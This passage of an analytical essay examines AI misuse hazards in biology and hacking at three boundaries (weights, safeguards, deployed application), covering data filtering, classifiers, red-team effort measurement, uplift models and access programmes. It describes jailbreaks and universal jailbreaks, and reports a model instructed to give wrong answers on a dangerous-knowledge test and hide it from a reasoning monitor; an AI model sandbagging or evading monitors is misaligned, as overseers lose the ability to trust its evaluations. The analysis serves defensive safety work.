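Removing only some of the relevant material seems to achieve much less. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full amount. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect.

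One explanation is that a model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, so filtering leaves a gap only if it removes nearly all of them. Model size may also matter, because larger models may learn more from each document, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they need more extensive filtering. The two studies are hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much they filtered, and because o4-mini and gpt-oss differed in more than their biology data. On the evidence so far, Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole scientific or engineering domains than for niche topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

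The Chinese company Moonshot ran a closer comparison in 2026, although for hacking rather than biology. Before publishing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

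| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the cuts had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. With the cuts, the model still completed 81% of the tasks, which would be strong evidence that the hazard was present if the hazard statement named hacking instead of a biological weapon. That score was also measured before any outside party had tried to raise it.

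The timing of the cuts may explain their limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned at the start was still there. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had filtered their data from the beginning of training.

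Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work. Maier reports that nobody at Moonshot set out to train an attacker. The skill grew as the company scaled up training on general data and tasks that included security material. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's coding ability, and someone who can find a flaw to repair it has most of what they need to exploit it. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to isolate, because a model can be good at most jobs without it. Even so, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents.

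### Comparison with other available models

Both OpenAI and Moonshot justified publication partly by comparing their models with others. OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. Moonshot's principle is to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It compared its model with the best closed models, which it said were still ahead.

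These are claims about *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. They are relevant to a decision about release, but they don't remove the hazard. The hazard statement concerns one set of weights, while the availability of other dangerous models is a fact about the environment. If two companies each publish a model that meets the statement, the hazard stays on both their lists.

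Comparisons of this kind can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If every new open model is only slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the series reaches a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Moonshot's principle has a similar weakness, because its limit rises whenever a closed model improves. The UK AI Security Institute has put open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in its cyber tests. The institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

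Comparing open and closed models by test score can also mislead, because the developer of a closed model can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open model can therefore be more dangerous than a closed one with the same or even a higher score.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety does not reside in the model, because whether an output is harmful depends on how it is used, and the model usually lacks that context. The same persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on a link that the sender adds later. A model that refused to write such emails in order to stop criminals would also be useless to honest businesses that need them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences against misuse to be mainly outside the model,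 for example in the systems that scan email for fraud.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that some interventions belong at the model level. He and his opponents can agree that context matters, but they differ over whether it matters so much that developers should look for protection almost entirely outside the model.

Published weights create a difficulty for each side. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the model lacks the information to distinguish a student from an attacker, and the gpt-oss results strengthen their case against relying on refusals, which an attacker with the weights can remove. But many of the outside defences they might prefer are missing when weights are published. Nobody checks the identity of a person who runs their own copy or reviews the conversation, so the only defences left outside the model are those of the wider society.

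How much the missing context matters also depends on the kind of help. Millions of people have honest reasons to want a persuasive email, but far fewer need detailed help with the steps specific to a biological weapon. A developer could leave those steps out of a general-purpose model with little effect on most users. The argument from context is strongest where dangerous and ordinary uses require the same knowledge, as they often do in software security, and weaker where they require different knowledge.

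O'Keefe's position fits data filtering well, because a missing capability still protects when nobody knows who is asking or why. But few interventions have achieved this at a realistic budget. Filtering protected small models against a low-budget attack, halving the biology data made no substantial difference to gpt-oss, and Moonshot's model still solved four in five tasks after the cuts. An intervention belongs at the model level only if it keeps R above the budget, and nobody has yet shown this for a highly capable open model.

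Keeping the weights private is the developer's most dependable control at this boundary, because it doesn't rely on any technique for removing knowledge. The control lies outside the model, since the file is the same whether it is on one server or on thousands. The developer gives up the benefits of openness and has to prevent theft, but it can put the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for between the model and its users, and repair them when they fail.

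## The hazard at the boundary of the model with its safeguards

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can check each request before the model answers it and each reply before the user sees it. The safeguarded-model boundary brings these checks inside the system, along with the model's training to refuse. The hazard is now:

*The model with its safeguards returns a reply that materially advances the prohibited project, to a requester who spends less than a stated effort.*

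When the boundary includes the safeguards, the capability can stay in the model as long as the developer stops the system from delivering it, whereas at the weights boundary the developer had to remove the capability or keep the file away from outsiders.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. An analyst who considers only the weights would write the same hazard list for both products, but one who includes the safeguards needs a separate list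 for each, because a reply that Fable blocks may reach a Mythos user.

Like the budget at the weights boundary, the limit on effort is necessary, because no known safeguard stops everyone. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

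The hazard at this boundary concerns a single reply, because the safeguards act on each exchange and the developer has to stop the help there. One reply would rarely be enough for an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If somebody spreads a project over many harmless-looking exchanges, it has to be caught at the level of the application, which keeps a history.

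### Controls on a single exchange

The first control is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. An outsider with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away, but a user of the developer's servers can only send text and so has to find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a forbidden answer out of the model. Developers invent attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that this training was improving but that attackers routinely devised new jailbreaks.

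Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that look for forbidden content. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. An input classifier checks every request and rejects the harmful ones before they reach the model. An output classifier then checks the request and the reply together, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer.

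When a classifier fires in Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, the system sends the request to a model with less biological capability instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

OpenAI uses two tiers of checks for GPT-6 Astra because checking every message thoroughly would be expensive. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a second check has finished.

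Several layers are better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training fails on one dangerous request in 20 and the classifiers also miss one in 20. If the failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 400 gets through, but if the same disguise fools both layers, one in 20 still does. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

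The developer also chooses each classifier's threshold (how suspicious a message must be before the classifier blocks it) and controls how quickly it repairs weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. This works only if somebody reports or notices the jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic was paying rewards for reports and hiring outside firms to watch public forums and black markets.

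Some repairs take longer, about three weeks in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak technique soon led the US government to impose export controls on it. The company withdrew the model, and withdrawal was the safeguard for most of the period before it returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

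### False negatives and false positives

A classifier can let through a message it should have blocked (a *false negative*) or block a harmless one (a *false positive*). Changing a given classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Because very few people want to build a biological weapon, even a good classifier blocks mostly innocent users. Suppose ten out of a million biology conversations are dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless conversations. More than 99.9% of the conversations it blocks are harmless, and one dangerous conversation still gets through. A stricter threshold might catch that one, but could block tens of thousands more harmless conversations.

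A low false-negative rate can also understate the hazard, because an attacker can try again. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard failure rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result.

Anthropic accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology queries because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, across all subjects, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

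In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Changing the threshold alone would have let more dangerous requests through, but a classifier that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can both miss fewer dangerous requests and flag fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't give a rate.

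### Hazards that safeguards create

A false positive can itself be a hazard: *the safeguards withhold an answer that a clinician or vaccine researcher needs for legitimate work.* In a bad enough environment, such as a clinic where the doctor has no specialist to call or an outbreak in which every day matters, a patient could die. This loss differs from the one in the worked example, where a biological agent causes the deaths. An analyst who started only from deaths caused by attackers would leave this loss off the list and conclude that the safest system refuses everything.

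Fable 5's safeguards affected both healthcare professionals and biology researchers. The August update gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Falling back to a weaker model does less harm than refusing, because the researcher still gets an answer, but the researcher loses the capability that makes the stronger model useful.

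Part of this problem cannot be solved at this boundary. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could therefore send the same message, and no threshold can separate identical messages. Distinguishing the senders requires checking who they are, and those checks belong to the application.

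As with gpt-oss, refusals can hide a model's capability from testers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. The model scored 63%, below the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

### A safety case for safeguards

Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold. The developer already knows that the unprotected model could help with a large-scale harm, so it can't argue that the model is incapable.

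The attackers in question are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An *attempt* means more than two weeks of work towards the harm. The argument has the following structure:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not raise this class of risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
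| C2: Help along that pathway stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain and the developer follows its policies | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| C2.2: Its evaluations give a cautious estimate of risk one month ahead | Safeguard tests and an uplift model |
| C2.3: That estimate is below the threshold | The calculated result |
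| C3: The safeguards stay in place and remain effective | The developer's commitments, and the lack of an outsider able and motivated to remove them |

Most of what must be shown falls under C2.2. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask, and the safeguards under test must be no stronger than those real users face. The testers must be better at evading safeguards than a typical novice, and the model must behave in the tests as it does in use.

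### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

The developer hires a *red team*, people whose job is to attack the system, and gives them a set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write the requests and keep them secret from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise prepare for the test rather than for real attackers. If the real requests are too dangerous to show the red team, the developer can use safer substitutes but must justify the choice.

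Testers may word requests however they like, attack the easiest ones first, and use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each tester's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the end of the test.

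A universal jailbreak, which works on many requests, would distort these curves. A tester who found one could get answers to the entire set of requests in an afternoon, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day and spends the rest of the time on other parts of the project. The developer might fix the weakness before the attacker returned with more questions. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update its safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests, as well as every 24 hours.

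The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time it would have banned them and adds the time needed to open a new account to their score. A second red team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a replacement account took two days, a tester with three would-be bans would have six days added. Bans and identity checks are product controls, so this safety case already extends into the application boundary.

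### From effort to risk

Hours of effort matter only in relation to how long attackers are willing to try. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an *uplift model*, which uses two curves. The *time-cost curve*, P(t), gives a novice's chance of success after spending time t on an attempt. The *willingness-to-pay distribution*, f(t), describes how long novices persist before they give up. The expected harm is

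risk = number of attempts × damage per success × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without it:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk without the assistant

To find the time-cost curve with safeguards, the developer starts from the curve for the unprotected model and adds the time that the red team needed. If a novice needs time w to reach some stage with the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards on the way takes a further v, then

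P_safeguarded(w + v) = P_unprotected(w)

For example, if evading the safeguards would add 60 days to 30 days of work, the novice's chance of success after 90 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without them.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Of 100 would-be attackers, 80 give up after a month and 20 persist for a year. Their chances of success are:

| | 80 who give up after a month | 20 who persist for a year | Expected successes |
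|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 0.8 |

The unprotected model's expected number of successes is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8. Its uplift is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 expected successes, and safeguards reduce this to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The developer would multiply these figures by the damage per success to get the expected harm.

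Four fifths of the reduction comes from the 80 people who give up early. Safeguards lower the persistent group's chance only from 5% to 4%. Whether the hazard is present therefore depends on how much effort the hazard statement allows. In this example, the safeguards prevent the hazard if the limit is a month, but not if it is a year.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak becomes public and the safeguards fail completely. With their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attempts take a long time and even people who had already started still have work to do. A developer that responds within one month would be in time. But if an attacker needed only a few replies from the model or a few days, they could do the damage before the developer repaired the safeguards. The researchers leave such cases as an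 open problem.

### Facts from outside the boundary

The calculation depends on the number of attempts, the attackers' persistence, their chances of success without AI, and the damage a success would cause. These are facts about the environment that no test of the safeguards can supply, so the developer uses experts' estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally more useful than having no model.

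A change in one of these estimates can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the developer's threshold is one additional expected success. With 20 persistent attackers, the uplift is 0.6 and the developer can release the model. If 40 of the 100 attackers are persistent, the expected number of successes is 1.6 with the same safeguards and 0.4 without the assistant. The uplift of 1.2 is above the threshold, so the developer can't release the model.

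The uplift also depends on what other companies do. If a rival's model raised the persistent group's chances without this assistant from 1% to 3%, the baseline would rise to 0.6 and the uplift would fall to 0.2, but the expected successes with the assistant would still be 0.8. Open-weight developers face this difficulty with marginal risk, and it is a reason to report the total as well as the uplift.

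The researchers also make the simplifying assumptions that attempts arrive at a steady rate, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They accept that some of these are false but think a developer can choose numbers cautious enough to compensate. However, people may ignore a risk model that is so cautious it keeps predicting disasters, or the model may burden developers for no benefit.

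Two of the claims about the system itself have also become harder to defend since 2025. Clymer and colleagues supported the claim that a model behaves in tests as it does in use partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. OpenAI has since instructed GPT-6 Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. However, GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, and Clymer and colleagues' other argument, that a model is unlikely to want to help novices build weapons, still stands.

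The support for C3 focused on outsiders who might remove the safeguards, but a developer can also leave them off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A good red-team result would not have applied to those conversations. C3 needs evidence that the classifiers are running everywhere the developer thinks they are, such as regular checks of live traffic.

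### Safeguard tests published in 2026

The most detailed recent biology figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI tested the model's own refusals without the classifiers, and SecureBio tested a version with safeguards.

| Test | System tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused unnecessarily | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
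| Severe biology jailbreak prompts resisted | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| SecureBio's harmful requests refused | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's harmless requests allowed | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

In both sets of results, false negatives fell and false positives rose. On SecureBio's test, the share of harmful requests that got an answer fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. The answers counted in the 17.1% did not necessarily give working help. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it didn't count as refusals varied considerably in risk.

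The jump from 10.3% to 98.2% exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the new score more convincing. GPT-6 Astra also improved on earlier models in OpenAI's tests where an attacker adapts over several messages and the model fails if any attempt succeeds.

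These figures are success rates, but the hazard statement and the uplift model require a measure of the attacker's effort. OpenAI's closest figure is the estimated 200,000 GPU-hours it used for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, which doesn't show how long an attacker would need. Four outside companies also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Their failure is better evidence than a failure by ordinary users would be, because they had more information, including which layer had blocked each attempt.

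AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This was a large improvement, but several hours is far less than the month that the less persistent attackers in the invented example were willing to work. A novice would probably take longer than AISI's experts, unless the novice could buy or copy somebody else's method.

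The summaries of AISI's work up to late October 2026 give no newer figure for the effort needed to get past biological safeguards. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of expert work a less reliable measure of that effort, because an attacker may be able to replace skill with computing power. Effort estimates should therefore include money and computing power as well as time.

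Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and judges the remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible". This judgement does not necessarily apply to other developers, because AISI found that robustness varied widely between systems. AISI said the difference was usually due to "how much company effort and resource" went into the defences (quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*).

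## The hazard at the boundary of the deployed application

When a vaccine researcher and an attacker send identical messages, a deployed application has more to go on than the text. It has user accounts, a history of past sessions, instructions, tools and connected documents, and a company that decides who may sign up. The application boundary puts all of these inside the system, and the hazard becomes:

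*The application lets an unauthorised account holder gather, over any number of sessions and with the tools supplied, enough help to complete a step of the prohibited project that they could not otherwise complete.*

Reversing the statement gives a requirement that allows legitimate research. The company only has to keep this help from unauthorised people, so it can still give it to a vaccine laboratory.

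"Unauthorised" has to cover purpose as well as identity, or the statement would miss insiders. Nobody can authorise the prohibited project, so a vetted virologist who starts working on it becomes an unauthorised account holder despite having a valid login. "Account holder" means the person, because one person can open many accounts. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of that model, people who extract the capabilities of AI models for their own use often use thousands of fake accounts to do so.

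### History, tools and documents

The words "any number of sessions" bring in help that builds up. Let K be the set of things that a person lacks for one step and cannot get elsewhere, and let r₁ to rₙ be the useful content of the replies they collect. K has at least one item, because otherwise the person could complete the step without the application. The hazard is present if the replies together can cover everything in K:

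K ⊆ r₁ ∪ r₂ ∪ … ∪ rₙ

Suppose K has 20 items and the classifiers block any reply that supplies more than two of them. Ten replies with two new items each would all pass the classifiers and together complete the step. A combination that is dangerous at a wide boundary is normally dangerous at a narrower one too, but not here, because the account's history is a new condition, like the train's movement in the automatic door example. The company can find this hazard only by examining that history.

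Tools can give an application abilities that the model lacks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 open-source software for designing proteins, which drug developers use to find molecules that attach to a target in the body. Outside laboratories tested its designs for 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic gives no result for the model without the software, so it isn't clear how much the software contributed. The company has also previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. An application with a tool like that could carry out part of a step as well as explain it.

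An application maker can also undo the filtering of a model's training data by connecting the model to a database that contains the removed knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the missing knowledge, the models could use it.

### Who holds each control

Up to three parties hold the controls at this boundary, though one company can play more than one of these roles:

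| Party | States it can change |
|---|---|
| Application maker | Instructions, tools, data sources, who may sign up |
| Model provider | Usage rules, which model and safeguards each account gets, suspension of accounts |
| Customer organisation | Which staff have access, what they may use it for, local logs and reviews |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows how a provider and a customer can divide the work of preventing misuse. It is an application form, with terms attached, for organisations that want to use the company's mainline models in biological research. OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The customer declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insiders (such as regular reviews of who has access) and a named person who monitors insider threats. It may use the models only for the research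 in its approved application, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. The customer is better placed to notice a member of staff behaving oddly, while OpenAI can suspend the whole organisation's access at any time.

OpenAI has separate rules for GPT-Rosalind, its family of specialist models for the life sciences. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: the research must be beneficial, the organisation must have good governance and safety oversight, and use must be limited to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI first offered access to customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026.

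OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers: Discovery, for everyday scientific work, and Research, which covers frontier biology and includes the newest model. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, so it relies more on vetting where the model is most capable. This is reasonable if the vetting works, but a malicious insider at a Research organisation would have the stronger model and lighter monitoring.

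Even an approved organisation has to set its permissions correctly. OpenAI tells administrators of larger institutional workspaces to switch GPT-Rosalind off for ordinary members and on for a special role. If a person has two roles, "off" in one does not override "on" in the other. An administrator could therefore remove someone from the research group without ending their access, because another role still grants it. The model and its safeguards would be working as intended, and the hazard would come from a setting that only the customer controls.

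Anthropic runs a similar scheme for computer security, the Cyber Verification Program. An organisation applies once, and its administrators can then choose which colleagues take part. Individuals can also apply, but only for the "Defense" level of access. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without retention.

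Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for the many businesses that don't want a supplier to hold their conversations, with a phased introduction from autumn 2026. The customer stores the data on cloud infrastructure that it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. This protects privacy, and those staff may understand an unusual request better than Anthropic would. It also moves a control from the provider to the customer, which is a weakness if the reviewer is the person misusing the model or if the whole organisation is a front.

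*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Verifying that these users were real scientists would not necessarily have excluded them. An identity check has to be combined with a check on what users are doing, which is why OpenAI's terms tie access to an approved purpose. However, the terms are not evidence that customers carry out the duties they set. A safety case would need such evidence, for example from a test in which an approved employee deliberately asks for help outside the approved project and the organisation measures how long it takes anyone to notice.

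### Three products built on one model

Suppose three companies build products on the same model. One makes a chemistry tutor for schools, another makes a tool for verified biosecurity laboratories, and the third offers a general assistant to the public. The weights are identical, but each product needs its own version of the hazard:

| Product | Account holders | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry tutor | Pupils with accounts from their school | Over any number of lessons, the tutor gives an account holder help with the prohibited project that goes beyond the syllabus |
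| Biosecurity laboratory tool | Named staff of verified laboratories | The tool gives specialist help to somebody outside the approved staff, or to a member of staff for work outside an approved project |
| General assistant | Members of the public whose purpose nobody has checked | Over all their sessions, the assistant gives an account holder enough help to complete a step they could not otherwise complete |

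Suppose each product receives the same request and could reply with the same detailed explanation of why an experiment with a dangerous pathogen keeps failing and how to fix it.

The laboratory tool needs to give this reply because its users may be developing a vaccine or a diagnostic test, and they bought the tool for this kind of problem. In hazard-set notation, giving the reply to an approved researcher on an approved project belongs to N(B), the states that the system needs for its purpose. If a false positive caused the tool to withhold the reply, that would be a hazard. But the same reply is hazardous if somebody has stolen the researcher's login. An analyst therefore has to classify the reply together with its recipient and their purpose.

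The tutor's maker can block the reply with almost no loss to pupils, because no chemistry lesson requires it. The decision is harder for the general assistant, because some of its users have good reasons to ask and the company doesn't know which ones. The company must either withhold the reply from everyone or find out more about its users.

Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company sends general users' questions about life-science research to its Opus models, but participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program can ask Mythos these questions. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a vaccine researcher in another country counted as a general user and still faced the hazard of having help withheld.

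OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme closer to the imaginary laboratory tool. The programme gives access to vetted partners who are building new applications to defend against biological threats.

A company can also divide access by task, as Anthropic does for computer security. It lets general users of Fable 5.1 use the model to look for software flaws, which helps them repair the software, but not to develop ways of exploiting those flaws. It sends requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) to Opus models. Defenders who need more access can apply for verification.

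A product's purpose doesn't determine which controls it needs. OpenAI includes scientific education among the approved uses of its biology programme, provided an institution supervises it. A university course could qualify, since the university knows its students and can answer for them. But a company could not use GPT-Rosalind to build a tutor that it sells to schools, because OpenAI does not allow the model in customer-facing products.

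The tutor's maker should also not rely solely on instructing the model to discuss only school chemistry, because a user might get the model to ignore that instruction. The underlying model is the one that the biosecurity laboratories use, and if the instruction failed, only the provider's safeguards would limit its answers. The maker should therefore choose the version with the strictest safeguards. It can also leave out databases and laboratory software that pupils don't need, which is more dependable than an instruction because no prompt can give the tutor access to a tool that its maker never connected.

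### A boundary around one specific output

A product with many uses is hard to analyse because "use of the general assistant" covers everything from recipes to virology. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon met this problem when they adapted STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas developed, to AI. The 2026 revision of *From Silos to Systems* presents their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), with three case studies. They drew three boundaries in each. The table gives one hazard for every boundary:

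| Case study | During preparation | Inside the product | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Training data has the wrong labels | Model does not meet performance requirements | Physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
| Automated insulin dosing | Model chooses the wrong dose in simulation | Artificial pancreas gives the patient the wrong dose | Physician cannot monitor the patient |
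| Text-to-image generator for planning a video | Training data contains harmful content | System generates an unsafe image | Video spreads false and harmful information |

The researchers placed the boundaries where people working on the systems said they had control. Developers could choose the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned from them, so a boundary around the model alone was not very useful. The guideline leaves the number of boundaries to the analyst, and three has no special significance.

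For the image generator, the researchers drew the boundary around making and publishing one specific output, such as a storyboard for a client's video. They had considered "use of the demo" but rejected it as too vague to show whether a given hazard could be controlled inside it. The more specific boundary made the controls clear. The filmmaker chooses the prompts, filters screen the prompts and images, and somebody decides whether to publish the result.

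The same reasoning justifies the word "step" in the application hazard. A company trying to prevent "misuse of the assistant" doesn't know what to look for. If experts divide the prohibited project into steps, the company can look for accounts that have gathered most of the help a particular step requires.

Each of the image generator's three hazards can contribute to the next, since harmful training data makes an unsafe image more likely, and an unsafe image can end up in a harmful video. But a video can also mislead people even if every image in it is harmless, for example if the narration describes a generated image as a real event. An output filter would not block any of those images, just as a classifier may not flag any of the ten replies that together complete a step.

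*From Silos to Systems* also identifies causes inside the company that makes the product. For instance, the safety team may deliver its filter requirements too late, and the product team may then launch with settings chosen for a different use. Tests of the finished filter could show that it performs badly but not why.

In the sepsis case, much of the hazard depends on whether the hospital requires physicians to follow the alarm, even when the software is the same. A false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary antibiotics if physicians must follow it, because the alarm then in effect controls their decisions instead of only informing them.

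PHASE has some weaknesses as a model for AI hazard lists. The supplement to *From Silos to Systems* gives three factors for choosing a boundary: what the designers control, how much the analyst knows, and what the analysis is for under existing rules. Considering the analyst's knowledge is practical, but it lets a secretive company keep parts of its system out of an outsider's analysis. The list of losses for the image generator is also incomplete. The researchers based it on the values of artists, engineers and specialists in responsible AI, and it includes lost creativity, quality and reputation. It omits harm to a viewer who believes the false video, although the researchers name viewers as stakeholders. In the worked example, the equivalent mistake would be to ask biologists and AI developers what they value and leave out the people who might catch the disease.

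### A company that assures only its own configuration

The companies that make the tutor and the laboratory tool may have no control over the model they buy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through this situation with a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

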